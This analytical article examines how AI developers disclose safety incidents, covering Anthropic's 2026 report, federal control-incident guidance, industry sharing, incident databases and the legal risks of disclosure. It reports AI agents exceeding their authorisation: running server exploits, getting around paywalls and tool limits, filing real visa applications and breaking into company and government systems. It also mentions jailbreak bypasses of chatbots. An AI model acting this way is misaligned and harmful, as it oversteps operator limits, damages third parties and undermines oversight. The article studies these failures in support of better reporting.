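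Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also includes events whose real-world impact the company called minimal. It describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can't easily check its judgement of the impact without the names, although the Philadelphia police did confirm their own case.

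### Harmful answers get averages

Developers don't seem to publish comparable reports about harmful chatbot answers. They mostly publish averages. OpenAI's system cards estimate how often a new model will break a rule, and its 2025 post on mental health gave percentages of users who showed signs of distress. Readers can't use either to find out what happened in a particular conversation, which version of the model was involved, when staff noticed or whom they told.

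Anthropic's posts about the Fable 5 bypass are closer to a case report, but the company wrote them after the government had ordered restrictions on the model. xAI let Grok generate much of the early explanation of the sexualised images it had produced.

There are some good reasons for the difference. A developer whose service produces hundreds of prohibited answers a day can't write a report on each, and a report on a suicidal user's conversation could expose that user without their consent. The owner of a system is also the obvious party to notify when an agent breaks into it. When a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the person affected is usually the user, who already has the answer and may not know it is wrong.

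If monitoring finds that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous drug dose, the developer could send the user a short correction in the same conversation. This would take little effort and might prevent an injury. Car makers write to owners about faulty brakes for the same reason. A correction wouldn't work for someone who wanted weapon instructions, but many harmful answers go to people who asked in good faith.

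Developers could also publish a few detailed cases instead of hundreds of thin ones. A useful report would describe a bypass that worked on many subjects or a dangerous answer that recurred. It would give the dates, the model versions and the results of the fix, but could leave out the prompt and the user's identity. The October reports on agents already follow roughly this pattern.

### Reporting to Washington

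Federal officials began setting up a reporting process in October. One of Anthropic's disclosures that month involved a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

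The White House's new task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force assigned the design of the process to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research at the Department of War. The task force is interested in jailbreaks as well as breaches and hacks, so there could eventually be a federal channel for reporting a bypass like Amazon's. Until the process exists, developers have to guess how serious a bypass must be before they report it, because the instruction to disclose immediately doesn't set a threshold.

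In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court.

A day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more detailed voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced agents. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Developers can send the three agencies information about both.

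The visa applications look like a control incident. The Gemini break-ins are harder to classify. Gemini got into real companies, but it had been told to attack a target with the same name as one of them, so Google could argue that the model was following instructions. The federal definition at least focuses on what the agent did and which limits it crossed, and outsiders can check those more easily than whether a model was misaligned.

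Most bypasses fall outside the definition of a control incident, because the guidance doesn't treat the model's actions as the primary cause when an adversary directs them. Hoefer considers this distinction sensible, because in a jailbreak somebody is trying to make the system misbehave. It is sensible for engineers, who need different repairs for the two problems. But it also means that the most detailed federal guidance on AI incidents is of little use to a developer whose public chatbot has just given somebody attack code. The guidance doesn't fit an unprompted bad answer to a suicidal user any better, since it is about agents in training and testing.

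Much of the guidance would still suit chatbots if adapted. It recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause, write a report afterwards and strengthen controls before restarting the system. After a serious bypass, a chatbot developer could do all of this except perhaps the last, because keeping a popular chatbot offline until the repair is ready costs much more than pausing a test.

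The choice of recipient may affect how much companies report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats reporting to a regulator and reporting to a non-regulatory agency as different designs. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 in June. A developer that only partly understands a bypass might reasonably wonder whether others in the department would read its report.

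### Warnings between companies

Developers also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, a progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026, and a brief from May 12, 2026 called *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. All three were published before the summer's break-ins became known.

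Those break-ins illustrate what sharing could achieve. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the problems behind Google's case had also led to incidents with other developers' models. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, four months before Google's. If Anthropic had noticed it then and warned the tester and the other developers, somebody might have fixed the exercises before Gemini used them. Instead, Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public admission in July.

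Private sharing is probably better suited to bypasses, because companies can exchange the working prompt without publishing it. Mindgard's bypass of ChatGPT also worked on Grok. With private sharing, xAI could have tested for it as soon as OpenAI learned of it. But private sharing doesn't help users decide which product to trust, and competing companies may be slow to admit weaknesses to each other.

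The nonprofit MITRE runs another private site where companies can confidentially report malicious acts such as tampering with a model, feeding it hostile data or cloning a voice. The site is better suited to reporting attacks than to reporting that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question.

### What incident databases can count

Because companies report so little, people who want to know how often AI causes harm usually turn to public databases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a 2025 study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that developers and users reported too few incidents. The databases therefore depend heavily on journalists.

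Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software to collect news and uses a broader definition. According to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in 2025, while the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, enough to match that total in about three and a half months. The gap comes at least partly from differences in method and definition, so the totals can't be compared.

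Neither total is a failure rate. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year, but reports can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. If chatbots gave 10,000 dangerous answers in each of two years, and newspapers covered about 20 of them in the first year and 30 in the second, the database would show a 50% rise with no change in the chatbots. News articles also can't supply the number of conversations needed to calculate a rate, and they don't report successful refusals.

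The databases are better for learning what kinds of harm occur. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault, taken from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. The study left out the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand. Two researchers recorded who was harmed, what kind of harm it was and what had gone wrong, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

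Malicious use was the most common cause, in 198 incidents. Hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56. The researchers recorded failed safety guardrails in only 13 incidents and weakness against adversarial prompting in 19. Even if no incident had both problems, the two would account for just over 6% of the total.

These categories don't show how often safeguards fail. When somebody makes a fake nude of a classmate, "malicious use" describes the person, but the tool's safeguards may also have failed or never existed. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an open-source model, whose users can often remove any safeguards. They also warn that guardrail problems may be underreported because companies have no duty or incentive to publish what they find in testing.

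In most of the incidents, the people harmed hadn't used the AI system themselves but were, for example, the subjects of deepfakes or the targets of scams. This is a problem for any reporting system that relies on users, because someone who makes a deepfake is very unlikely to report it. Where an article didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case, so the study isn't a strict count of injuries. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

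Company filings are another possible source, since listed companies have to tell investors about important risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 American-listed companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing. Readers can't tell from a warning that "our AI may produce harmful content" whether this has happened, or how often. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so filings may become more informative about developers, though investors mainly want to know about events large enough to affect the share price.

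### Whether disclosure gets punished

A developer has reason to fear that an honest report will be used against it. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure.

The Hugging Face case supports this worry. After OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, California's attorney general and an AI safety group sued the company. Without the admission, they might have taken much longer to find out whom to sue. The European Commission reportedly plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published long accounts of their break-ins. The reported plans don't include Google, which said much less.

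Google and Anthropic are the closest comparison because similar testing mistakes led to break-ins at both. Anthropic volunteered the information, while Google waited until a newspaper raised the matter. Anthropic seems to face more trouble with regulators, but it also had more incidents to report, including some on government websites, so one pair of companies can't show that openness was the reason.

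However, much of the criticism from Albanese and the Philadelphia police was about delay. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, and Australia's government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. An email in August might not have prevented either outcome, but it would have removed the complaint that OpenAI withheld the news.

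Someone else's report of a Fable 5 bypass harmed Anthropic far more than its own disclosure of one. Anthropic said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had bypassed the model's safeguards, and nobody took the model offline in response. The government acted after it heard about a different bypass from Amazon's chief executive.

Legal penalties for what agents do are also uncertain. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when a model acted by itself. They conclude that companies are mostly not responsible for such attacks, although the lawsuits against OpenAI will test this.

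A larger study of consequences exists, but it can't settle the question. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to classify the responses described in news articles about AI incidents. They started with 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by one article, and could classify 6,893. About four in five of those mentioned at least one response from four groups that the researchers had added to an existing list:

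- corrections and restrictions
- legal and regulatory action
- financial measures
- avoidance or denial

These groups mix punishments with voluntary actions by companies, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five incidents led to a penalty. A lawsuit reported in an article may also have failed, and a promised repair may never have happened. The study doesn't test whether disclosure leads to punishment, which would require comparing incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily with similar ones that outsiders exposed.

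Disclosing a safeguard failure probably harms a company legally, and getting caught hiding one harms it more. A company that expects to be caught should therefore report early. But when only the developer can see the failure, such as a bypass in private conversations, the company may well be better off staying quiet. Governments depend most on the developer's honesty in these cases.

This is the best argument for protecting early reports. GovAI has recommended finding ways to encourage them, and aviation's confidential reporting system does so for pilots. A rule for AI could separate the first notice from the full account that OpenAI wanted to finish. The notice would give the date, the system affected and what the developer still didn't know, and courts couldn't treat it as an admission of fault. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia such a notice on August 12, and the agency could have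 started the repair four weeks sooner.

The protection should cover only the notice and leave the underlying records open to courts. Otherwise, a company could hide evidence from its victims by putting it in a report. The protection should also lapse if the developer delays reporting what it knows. A few days from discovery would be long enough to send a notice with three facts in it. A developer that searches its own records and finds an old incident should get the same protection as one that noticed at once, because otherwise Anthropic would have been safer not looking at the 481 million transcripts.
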